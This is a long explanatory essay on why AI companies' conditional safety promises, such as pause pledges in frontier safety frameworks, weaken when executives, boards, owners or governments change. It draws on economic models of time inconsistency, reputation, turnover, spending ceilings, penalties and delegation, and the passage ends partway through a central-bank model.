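# Keeping long-term AI safety promises credible when leaders, owners and governments change

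## What the promises are and who makes them

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published a policy on the most serious risks from its future systems. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet its own safety requirements. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version that omits this unconditional promise. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that the company cannot commit to such measures unilaterally when its competitors may go ahead without them.

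AI companies and governments have made many safety commitments, which are public statements that they will take, or refrain from, a stated action for safety's sake. Often the action is due only once a condition is met, such as a model reaching a named dangerous ability. This condition is called a distant trigger, because it may be met years after the announcement. In the meantime executives may leave, directors may resign, investors may sell the company and voters may change the government. The choice to keep or drop the promise then belongs to a successor, whoever holds that power when the trigger arrives. The difficulty is making the promise credible over that time, so that informed outsiders have good reason to expect someone to keep it even when that means giving something up.

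### How an if-then commitment works

Most of these promises appear in a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy linking dangerous abilities in its models to the safeguards it will apply. "Frontier" models are the most capable of their day. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

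These promises are built from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. If a model has ability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development until it does. Karnofsky's example is a model that can coach someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment applies if the model would give a person with a college education but no relevant expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months, a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who holds them run it, where terrorists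 would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

Anthropic's 2023 policy applied the same logic to a series of "AI Safety Levels". The company placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Before training such a model, Anthropic promised to have security strong enough to keep out most criminals and make theft expensive even for states. It also promised not to release the model unless world-class experts had tried to get dangerous help from it and failed.

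Anthropic promised to run the tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. It aimed to set the alarms to go off at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that training could pause in time. If an alarm went off and the safeguards were missing, training would stop while the company worked out how close the danger was. The policy did not define level 4, but Anthropic promised to do so before training a level 3 model.

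The same document contained duties that applied immediately. Anthropic was to publish a model card for each significant new model, describing its abilities and limits, and to restrict access to the weights to staff who needed it for their jobs. Immediate duties are easy to police. A model card, for example, either appears with the model or doesn't, and the people who made the promise also carry it out. Neither is true of a promise to stop that depends on a distant trigger. For years, keeping that promise requires little beyond running tests, and nobody can observe whether the company would really stop.

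Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer presents this as an advantage, because people who disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive can all sign. Those who think the abilities are imminent can expect real safeguards soon, while those who think them remote can expect to pay for some evaluations and not much else. But a promise that sceptics can sign while expecting to do so little is also weak evidence of what a signatory will do when it requires more. Anthropic's 2023 policy partly addressed this problem by committing the company to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. That duty applied immediately, even though a pause might be far off, and outsiders could in principle have asked to see the plan.

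### The main promises

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made the oldest of the well-known promises in its charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. The charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, and the charter has no provision for an outside judge to decide whether a rival qualifies.

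On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to let internal and external testers attack their models to find dangerous weaknesses, to protect model weights, to share what they learned about ways around safeguards, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. Most of these duties applied to the next generation of models and did not depend on a distant trigger. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not explain how test results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise to test.

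Ten months later, companies filled that gap, at least on paper, with commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government published them on May 21, 2024, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists among them Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Mistral AI from Europe, G42 from the Middle East and Zhipu from Asia. Each company agreed to publish thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard would suffice, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They gave themselves until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks.

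Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six signatories had published none, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had published other kinds of documents.

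The twelve frameworks differ a good deal in what they promise. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of them, conditions for halting development in eight, and provisions for updating the policy in all twelve. So even before Anthropic's change of February 2026, more of the frameworks provided for amendment than included a promise to stop. Five of the companies have since published or updated fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, still judged in its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that they have "weak teeth": some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

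A company can say what it would do in a given situation without committing to do it. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, urges them to distinguish such plans from binding commitments, but the two are easy to confuse. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal for shared safety standards. *People must remain in control of the future* includes the principle that progress past successive thresholds of ability should require a demonstration of sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the piece, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, but the principle describes what the industry should require and does not pledge OpenAI to stop. Anthropic's current policy similarly treats the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not "hard commitments".

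### Who makes the promises and who can change them

Executives usually draft and announce these documents, and boards of directors adopt them. Owners matter because they generally choose the board. Governments make their own promises in orders and statutes, and also collect promises from companies, as the White House did in 2023.

| Promise-maker | How a replacement happens | Who then holds the power to amend |
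|---|---|---|
| Executives | They resign, or the board dismisses them | The new chief executive, usually with the board's approval |
| Board | Terms end, directors resign, or those who appoint directors choose others | The new majority of directors |
| Owners | They sell their shares, or another company takes over | The new owners, through the directors they appoint |
| Governments | Voters, a party or a legislature removes them | The incoming government for orders and informal agreements, the legislature for statutes |

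In every row, whoever takes over the office also gains the power to amend the promise. A successor can drop it without special permission unless someone has entrenched it, which means making it harder to amend than an ordinary decision. This could be done by requiring a supermajority or an outsider's consent. The AI companies have entrenched little in their frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, but does not need the Trust's consent. The company has issued nine versions of the policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

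The same people can also fill more than one row. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, so on paper a separate owner oversees the company's board. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, all but two of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board in October 2026. The same people could loosen a promise as the company's directors and approve of the result on the owner's behalf.

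Turnover can also remove the recipient of a promise. The administration that obtained the 2023 commitments left office in January 2025, and its successor had no particular reason to check whether the seven companies were keeping them.

### Breach, rewrite and the two causes of failure

A promise-maker who no longer wants to do what a promise requires can breach it, by failing to follow a rule still in force, or rewrite it, by changing or removing the rule so that it no longer requires the unwanted action. A small episode at Anthropic involved both. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. The new version of the policy, published with the disclosure, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic's reason was that rushed tests are worse tests, which may well be right, and a three-day delay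 hardly matters. Still, anyone who counted only breaches would have recorded an improvement afterwards, even though part of the change was that the policy now required less frequent testing.

An escape clause is a provision, written in advance, that lets the promise-maker depart from the rule under stated conditions. The 2023 policy had a narrow one, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Karnofsky suggested a much wider clause, under which a company could stop complying if some actor outside the system was close to building more capable models. The breadth of the clause matters, but so does writing it in advance, because outsiders can then take it into account when they decide how much to trust the promise, whereas they see a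 rewrite only after the promise has been made.

Some cases are hard to label. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out the ideas that guide OpenAI's work without mentioning the charter's pledge to assist a rival. Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the company would no longer step aside. But the new document does not withdraw the pledge, and the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. It is unclear whether the company regards the clause as a rule in force.

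Vague wording causes a similar problem, because a company has no need to rewrite a commitment if nobody can establish that it was broken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

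A promise can fail through breach or rewrite, and either can happen for two reasons. The maker may have left the decision to a successor who never believed in the promise or never felt bound by it. Or the maker may have stayed and changed course, usually because of what economists call time inconsistency, in which a plan that was best for an actor when announced is no longer best for that actor when the time comes to carry it out. Dario Amodei was Anthropic's chief executive both when it made its pause pledge and when it dropped it, so a change of chief executive cannot explain that case.

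Promises dropped by a new leader need different remedies from promises dropped by a leader who has changed their mind. Keeping a trusted founder in control guards against a careless successor but does nothing about a founder who no longer wants to keep the promise. A penalty that applies to the company no matter who runs it could help in both cases. In practice the two causes are often hard to separate, because boards and owners sometimes replace a chief executive after deciding they want a new course.

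### Why budget rules and central banks are the closest comparison

The oldest frontier safety framework dates from 2023, so the record is too short to show what happens to such promises over several changes of leadership. Many countries have for decades had a similar kind of promise, the fiscal rule, which is a standing numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt or spending. Ministers tend to adopt one when restraint looks easy, and keeping to it gets harder later, in a recession or before an election, quite possibly under another party. Legislatures have rewritten these rules and used their escape clauses. Researchers can count breaches from published accounts, and governments have changed hands often enough for them to look for the effect of turnover.

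Independent institutions offer evidence on another remedy, delegation, which means giving a decision to a body that the promise-maker does not control day to day. A government that lets a central bank set interest rates is trying to bind both itself and its successors. This arrangement is tested when a new government wants lower rates and has the votes to change the bank's law or leadership. An AI company that let outside trustees or auditors decide on a pause would be trying to bind itself and its future leaders in much the same way.

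The comparison is inexact. A deficit is a number in the national accounts, whereas deciding whether a model could help a novice build a weapon takes judgement, often by the company's own staff. A deficit limit also applies every year, so voters and lenders can repeatedly see whether a government keeps it. The condition that triggers an AI company's promise may arise only once, so nobody would have had an earlier chance to see the company keep it. A buyer can also acquire an AI company, and with it the power to amend its promises, while nobody can buy a government outright. For that risk, the promises companies have made to win approval for takeovers are better precedents.

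## Why a promise weakens when its maker leaves: formal models

Economists have studied promises of this kind since the 1970s, mostly those made by governments and central banks. They can use their models to separate the two causes of failure. They first check whether the promise survives when one leader stays in office forever, then see what changes when that leader leaves.

### A leader who stays and wants the same things

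*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic account of time inconsistency. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. It could announce that it will never pay for dams there, and if people believed this, they would stay away. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost, even by the government's original standards. Builders foresee this, so they build, and army engineers later put up the dams.

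In this example, a policy of building no dams keeps people off the flood plain as long as nobody has built there. Once people have built, the policy can't influence where they build, and it leaves them exposed to floods. The policy's effects change even though nobody leaves office, changes their values or learns anything new.

Kydland and Prescott show the general problem with two periods. Social welfare S depends on what people do in each period, x₁ and x₂, and on the government's policy in each period, π₁ and π₂. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on the policy they expect later. A government that plans everything at the start takes this into account when it chooses π₂. Its calculation therefore includes the term

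(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁),

which is the effect of later policy on earlier behaviour, multiplied by the value of changing that behaviour. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ leaves this term out, because x₁ has already happened. The two choices generally agree only if the term is zero.

A promise to pause AI development has much the same structure. A company may hope that the promise will attract recruits who care about safety, or persuade regulators to hold off. By the time the trigger for pausing arrives, the company already has most of these benefits and faces what it would lose by pausing. The AI case is worse in one respect, because a company that abandons its promise may gain at the public's expense, whereas the government in the example breaks its promise for the public's good, since the dams are worth building by then.

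Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs the entire future at every step, so short-sightedness does not explain the failure. It occurs because nothing makes later policymakers consider how people's expectations of their choices affect earlier decisions. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, recalled how surprising it was to find this problem even in a society of identical households. Economists have proposed escape clauses, penalties and delegation as remedies, but a leader may also keep a promise just to be believed next time.

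### How much a reputation can support

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how far that motive goes. Their policymaker controls inflation, π, and the public forms an expectation of it, πᵉ. The cost in each period is

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ).

Inflation does harm, but inflation higher than people expected also brings a benefit, such as lower unemployment. The parameters a and b measure the size of the harm and the benefit, respectively.

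The best promise is zero inflation, which produces no loss if the policymaker keeps it and people believe it. But if they believe it, the policymaker can gain b²/2a by choosing inflation of b/a instead, a gain Barro and Gordon call the temptation. In their model, people who have been fooled expect high inflation in the next period and then trust the policymaker again. This punishment is also a loss of b²/2a, but because it comes later, the policymaker multiplies it by a discount factor q, which is below one. The discounted punishment is therefore always smaller than the temptation, so nobody should believe a promise of zero inflation.

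People can believe a less ambitious promise. The lowest inflation rate that reputation can support is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q), which at q = 0.95 is under 3 percent of the rate without any promise. So a modest commitment can deserve more trust than a demanding one from the same leader, however sincere the leader is about both.

The temptation to break a promise grows in emergencies. Barro and Gordon expect more inflation in wartime, when governments badly need money and care less about the future. A company whose model develops a dangerous ability during a close race with rivals would be in a similar position, because it would have more to lose by pausing.

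The theory does not determine how long distrust should last after a broken promise. If the policymaker could restore a lost reputation at once, the threat of losing it would have no effect. Permanent distrust would support the strongest promises. Many lengths in between are consistent with everyone behaving rationally.

### Adding the chance of leaving

Barro and Gordon discuss turnover in a footnote. If the game between the policymaker and the public may end at any time, a higher chance of ending has the same effect as a lower discount factor. If everyone knows when the game will end, cooperation breaks down from the first period. The policymaker has no reason to keep the promise in the last period, so the public will distrust it then regardless of what it did before. The threat of distrust therefore gives the policymaker no reason to keep the promise in the second-to-last period, and the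 same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for a leader facing a costly safety promise. Let C be the one-off cost to the leader of keeping it, and R the value to the leader of each further year of being trusted. Let d be the discount factor and h the yearly chance of leaving. A leader who keeps the promise pays C now. Next year the leader receives R only if still in office, which is worth d(1 − h)R today. The following year's trust is worth d²(1 − h)²R, and so on. Adding up all the years, the leader keeps the promise if

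C ≤ R × d(1 − h) / (1 − d(1 − h)).

If d = 0.95, a leader who will never leave would give up as much as 19R to keep the promise. A 12 percent chance of leaving each year lowers that limit to about 5R, a drop of nearly three quarters, even though the leader is still in office when the trigger arrives and has the same values as before. A leader who has already agreed to go next month has almost no reputational reason to keep the promise.

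The formula can set the limit too high. It assumes that a leader who breaks the promise loses trust for good. If outsiders forgive after a year, as in Barro and Gordon's model, the limit at 12 percent turnover is only about 0.84R. The formula also assumes that outsiders notice the breach. A company that rewrites its policy before the trigger arrives may lose less trust than one that breaches it, even if the effect on safety is the same. Finally, the formula assumes that outsiders still need to trust the company after the breach. If the pause was the only promise that mattered, and its trigger can arrive only once, R may be small afterwards.

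In other ways, the formula understates the leader's incentive to keep the promise. It assumes the leader gains nothing from trust after leaving, although many executives keep shares in their old company and care about their reputations. It also treats h as fixed, but the leader's decision could change it. A board might dismiss a chief executive for pausing, or for breaking a promise the board took seriously.

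### How often chief executives leave

The 12 percent figure is close to the observed rate of chief executive turnover at large companies. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) counted 59 new chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which is a rate of 11.8 percent. The rate for technology, media and telecommunications companies in the wider S&P 1500 was 14 percent. Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies* found a rate of 11 percent among more than 3,600 companies worldwide. *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O'Kelley and Combe, 2026) reported that 30 chief executives left S&P 500 companies in the first half of 2026, again about 12 percent a year.

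Many counts of chief executive turnover leave out those who lose their jobs when another company buys theirs. *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (Kaplan and Minton, 2006) includes takeovers and bankruptcies at Fortune 500 companies. Yearly turnover from 1992 to 2005 was 14.9 percent by this measure, compared with 11.8 percent for changes within continuing companies. The table puts these measured rates into the formula, keeping the illustrative discount factor of 0.95.

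| Group | Yearly exit rate | Largest cost worth bearing | Still in office after five years, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader who never leaves | 0% | 19R | 100% |
| S&P 500, 2025 (Spencer Stuart) | 11.8% | 5.2R | 53% |
| Technology, media and telecommunications, 2025 (Spencer Stuart) | 14% | 4.5R | 47% |
| Fortune 500, 1992–2005, with takeovers and bankruptcies (Kaplan and Minton) | 14.9% | 4.2R | 45% |
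| The same, 1998–2005 (Kaplan and Minton) | 16.5% | 3.8R | 41% |

A constant departure rate is a simplification, and some groups of chief executives have left faster. Kaplan and Minton found that only 35 percent of those in office in 1992 were still there in 1997, and 24 percent of those in office in 1998 were still there in 2003. The risk of departure also varies with time in office. In *CEO Tenure, Performance and Turnover in S&P 500 Companies*, Coates and Kraakman (2010) found that sales of companies peaked in the chief executive's fourth year, while other departures rose sharply after that.

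Coates and Kraakman also found that chief executives who owned at least 1 percent of their company's shares stayed much longer than hired managers with smaller holdings. These averages may therefore not fit AI companies, where a founder with a large stake may face a much lower h than the table suggests. But the rates cover only chief executives, and a promise can also lose its supporters on the board or among the owners.

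Poor results make a chief executive more likely to leave, which matters if a pause is expensive. In Kaplan and Minton's data for 1998 to 2005, a fall of 38 percentage points in a company's share return relative to its industry was associated with a 3.5-point rise in the yearly chance that the chief executive would leave a continuing company. If a pause kept the yearly exit rate at 15.3 percent instead of 11.8 percent, the limit would drop from 5.2R to 4.1R, before counting the value of the job itself. The link may be weaker now. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) reports a 2025 rate of 14 percent for the worst-performing quarter of the S&P 500 and 12 percent for the rest.

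### When the successor has different aims

So far turnover has only weakened the incentives of the leader in office. It also changes who that leader is. Suppose the trigger arrives after five years and the exit rate is the S&P 500's 11.8 percent, so that 53 percent of the original leaders remain. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that an original leader would keep the promise with probability 0.8 and a successor with probability 0.4. The overall chance is then

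0.53 × 0.8 + 0.47 × 0.4 = 0.61.

If successors' chance of keeping the promise rose from 40 to 70 percent, the promise would survive 75 percent of the time. If the original leaders were also only 40 percent likely to keep it, its chance of survival would be 40 percent however many of them left. Turnover does harm in this model only when successors are less reliable than the people they replace. It helps when they are more reliable. If the original leaders were 40 percent likely to keep the promise and their successors 80 percent, it would survive 59 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if nobody left.

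Where effort is best spent depends on how far off the trigger is. After ten years at the same rate, only 28 percent of the original leaders remain, and the first example's 61 percent falls to 51 percent. Beyond about five and a half years, successors are in the majority, so a small increase in their reliability does more good than an equal increase in the original leaders' reliability.

Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, considered a government that wants low public spending and knows that a bigger spender will replace it. It can't dictate the next government's budget, but it can leave a debt that makes spending harder. If it cares enough about holding spending down, it borrows more than it would if it were staying in power. Spending ends up between the levels that each government would choose if it always governed.

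Alesina and Tabellini (1987), in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy*, modelled a different disagreement, over what to spend money on. For example, one party might value defence and the other welfare. When the defence party borrows, it spends the money on defence. If it then loses the election, the welfare party has to repay the debt by spending less on welfare, which the defence party cares little about. Either party therefore borrows more when it is likely to lose, and more still when the two disagree strongly. In the basic model, a government certain of staying in power would settle at no debt.

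Pettersson Lidbom (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested these models on 277 Swedish municipalities over seven elections. He estimated that a right-wing government certain to lose office would raise its debt by 15 percent compared with one certain to stay. A left-wing government certain to lose would cut its debt by 11 percent, which fits Persson and Svensson's model and contradicts Alesina and Tabellini's. Four earlier studies had found no systematic evidence of such behaviour. The Swedish estimates also assume that, after accounting for factors such as population and income, a municipality's lasting characteristics affect its debt only through the government's risk of defeat. So there is some evidence, though not much, that politicians adjust debt according to their chances of losing office.

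Both models depend on some decisions being harder to reverse than others. A new government can reverse its predecessor's policies, but Alesina and Tabellini assume that it honours the debts. An AI company's leader who doubts the next one might similarly do better to take steps that are hard to reverse than to publish intentions, for example by paying now for security that a successor would inherit. The method works just as well for people with the opposite aims. A leader who expected a more cautious successor could release a model's weights to the public, which the successor could not undo.

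### Can an organisation outlive its leaders' short horizons?

Companies and parties often keep their promises for longer than any one person runs them, so the reputation condition must leave something out. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) offers one explanation. Suppose an organisation has a junior and a senior member. Each year the senior retires, the junior moves up and a newcomer arrives. The senior is about to leave, so has no reason to make an effort. But the junior will want help from next year's newcomer, and can expect it only by doing the work now. Cooperation can therefore continue indefinitely, even though everyone leaves within two years. Cremer concluded that it can make sense to give the youngest members the hardest tasks.

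Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved more generally that an organisation can sustain almost any arrangement that benefits all its members if they stay long enough and overlap for long enough. Alesina and Spear, in *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition*, applied the idea to political parties. A candidate near the end of a career may harm the party's future, but transfers between generations of politicians can reduce this conflict of interest.

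These results show that a promise can outlast its makers, but not that it will. Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*, objected that any later generation in the founders' position must do as well as the founders did. If the founders could start with a clean slate, their successors could presumably declare one too. A new chief executive does something like this when asking the public to forget the company's old policy and judge the company by its new one.

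*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (Xu and Potters, 2018) compared laboratory groups that replaced one member at a time with groups that replaced both members together. It found at best weak support for the idea that overlap increases cooperation, although newcomers in the overlapping groups did respond to what had happened before they joined. Cremer's model is also difficult to apply to AI companies because its junior members bear the burden, whereas the decision to pause belongs to the people at the top, who may have the least time left. A takeover that replaces the board and the executives together removes the overlap altogether.

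Ownership can also lengthen a leader's horizon. Kreps's *Corporate culture and economic theory* (1990) treats the firm as essentially a name that customers trust. An owner who buys the name can resell it for the same price if nobody has abused it, but an abused name is worthless. Even an owner who plans to leave next year therefore has a reason to behave well, because the sale price includes the value of future trust. In the reputation condition, a departing leader who could sell the remaining years of trust at full value would again lose up to 19R by breaking the promise, whatever the exit rate.

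Kreps's mechanism deals with owners who would all behave well given the right incentive, and is less reassuring when some owners are inherently worse than others. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market in which good and bad firms can buy names and customers can't see when a name changes hands. Names do trade, but in no equilibrium do only good firms buy the good names. Customers may therefore go on trusting a name after an undeserving owner has taken it over. In a later version of the model, Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, found that a name's price rises after a success and falls after a failure, but better firms still can't set themselves apart by buying better names. Filipovich (2000) showed that, when buyers are imperfectly informed, trade in names does not improve the quality of what firms sell and can make outcomes worse.

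The sale of a large AI company would be hard to hide, so outsiders would know to reconsider their trust, although they would still have to guess the new owner's intentions. A less visible change in who actually makes the safety decisions would be closer to Tadelis's case. Kreps's mechanism also works only if buyers will pay more for the company because of its promise. If they expect that dropping its pause pledge would increase earnings by more than the loss of trust would reduce them, the pledge lowers the sale price, and an owner preparing to sell has a reason to drop it first.

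## Escape clauses, penalties and delegation in formal models

A promise that nobody could drop would survive any change of leader, but few people would want to make one. Its author would have to guess how dangerous the model will be, how much harm a pause will do and how close rivals will be. Whoever is in charge when the condition for pausing is met will know much more about all of this, but will also have the strongest reasons to exaggerate that harm. Leaving everything to their judgement therefore isn't safe either.

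### Why the best rule is often a ceiling

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, looked for the best compromise between tying someone's hands and letting them react to news. Their main example is a person who will be tempted to save too little, but they apply the same mathematics to a government that is too fond of public spending. Citizens' welfare is

θU(g) + W(c),

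where g is public spending, c is private consumption and θ is the need for public spending that year. The government maximises (θ/β)U(g) + W(c) instead, with β below one, so it behaves as if the need were greater than it is. Only the government observes θ. Citizens can decide in advance which levels of spending to allow, and nothing else.

The trade-off exists only because the government alone knows θ. If an outsider could verify it, citizens could write down the right level of spending for every level of need. Outside testing of an AI company's models would similarly reduce the problem, although the company would still know more than anyone else about what a pause would cost it.

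Suppose θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, β is 0.8, and U and W are logarithms. The table gives public spending as a share of the country's resources.

| Need (θ) | Citizens' ideal | Government with no rule | Government under the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| 1.25 | 56% | 61% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 65% | 56% |

The best rule here is a ceiling of 56 percent, with complete freedom below it. The ceiling restricts the government whenever θ is above 1.0. In those cases θ averages 1.25, and citizens would want exactly 56 percent at that level. So the ceiling is too low for emergencies in which θ is above 1.25, and too high for those in which it is between 1.0 and 1.25.

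Letting the government choose its own spending when the need is very high would achieve nothing. A government facing a need of 1.3 wants to spend what citizens would want at 1.3/0.8, or about 1.6. The need never gets that high, so citizens would not want that much spending under any circumstances. The same is true for any need above 1.2. The best spending ceiling starts to bind slightly below 1.2, because there the harm from overspending still outweighs the benefit of letting the government act on what it knows about the need.

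A stronger bias (a lower β) calls for a tighter ceiling. In this example, the ceiling binds in 27 percent of cases if β is 0.9, and in every case if β is 0.5 or less, so that the government spends 50 percent whatever happens. A completely rigid rule can therefore be best, but only if the bias is large compared with the uncertainty about what the future will require.

Amador and colleagues prove that a simple ceiling is the best rule if, and only if, high levels of need do not become rare too quickly. (With β at 0.8, their condition allows the probability density to fall as fast as θ to the power of minus six, which is steep.) Where the condition fails, citizens can do better by also banning a band of middling amounts, since more governments will then move down to the bottom of the band than up to the top. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility*, corrected two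 of the paper's other results. They showed that the best rule can include a penalty that simply wastes resources, even when need takes only two possible values, and that the penalty can fall on the case of greatest need.

*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies the same trade-off for a central bank that knows more than the public about the state of the economy. A frontier safety framework that leaves a company free below some level of danger and stops it above that level has roughly the shape that is optimal in these models. But the citizens in the spending example can make forbidden choices impossible, whereas an AI company's leaders can still train a model that their policy forbids, so somebody has to give them a reason not to.

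### When the largest available penalty is small

Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, dropped the assumption that fiscal rules are automatically enforced. In their model, the government can borrow as much as it likes, and society can deter it only by announcing penalties in advance. These penalties are limited in severity and hurt society as well as the government.

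The best penalties turn out to be all or nothing. Since a penalty costs society something each time, it is better to impose the largest one rarely than to hand out moderate ones often, and the largest one also deters the widest range of governments. Under a condition on how likely different shocks are, the best rule is a deficit limit with no penalty for staying within it and the maximum penalty for any violation. Governments with little need to borrow stay below the limit, and those with somewhat more need borrow exactly up to it. Those with the greatest need may break it. The dividing line between the last two groups is the level of need θ at which

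θU(limit) + βδV(limit) = θU(breach) + βδ[V(breach) − P].

Here U is the benefit of the spending that each level of borrowing pays for, V is the value of the future after that borrowing, δ is a discount factor and P is the maximum penalty.

Society can either set the limit high enough that every government would respect it, or set a tighter limit and accept that some governments will break it. Halac and Yared show that the tighter limit is better if and only if penalties are weak and large shocks are unlikely. Under those conditions, a breach does not mean that the rule is badly designed. Harsher penalties allow a tighter limit and reduce the range of shocks that lead to a breach.

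In the spending example, large needs are as common as small ones, so the best response to a weak penalty is a higher ceiling. If a penalty just severe enough to keep the neediest government at 56 percent were halved, the ceiling would have to rise to about 58 percent. With no penalty, the ceiling would rise to 65 percent, which is what the neediest government would spend anyway.

A safety promise whose only penalty is embarrassment is close to that end of the scale. If strong temptations to break it are common, its makers should promise only what they would do even under the worst pressure, which may be little more than they would do without a promise. If strong temptations are rare, they can promise more and expect to break the promise occasionally. This works tolerably for budgets, because a deficit limit that fails in a deep recession still restrains the government in other years. A pause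 pledge that comes due only once offers no similar benefit if it is broken.

An all-or-nothing penalty also does not limit the size of a breach. Because the penalty is the same for every breach, a government that has decided to accept it will borrow as much as it would have without any rule. Similarly, a company that had already received bad press for ending a pause early would gain nothing more by moving slowly.

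Graduated penalties would be better if they harmed only the offender. Halac and Yared note that such penalties, over a wide enough range, could produce the ideal level of borrowing in every case. A fine is fairly close to this kind of penalty, because the public receives the money. Forcing a company to withdraw a useful product is more like the penalties in Halac and Yared's main model, because it also harms the company's customers.

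All this assumes that someone will reliably impose the penalty. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2017) models a government with no outside enforcer, which complies only if it prefers doing so to the punishment that would follow. Later governments, acting in their own interest, have to impose that punishment. According to Halac and Yared's later paper, the punishment is a period of overspending, after which the limit returns. Such a threat works only on leaders who care what happens to the rule later.

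### Giving the decision to someone stricter

Instead of punishing the wrong decision, a promise-maker can let someone else decide. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. A simplified version of the model shows why. Society's loss is

(π − πᵉ − z − k)² + χπ².

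In the first term, inflation π above the expected rate πᵉ raises employment, a bad shock z lowers it, and k is the amount by which society would like employment to exceed its normal level. The weight χ measures how much society dislikes inflation. The central banker minimises the same expression with a larger weight w in place of χ.

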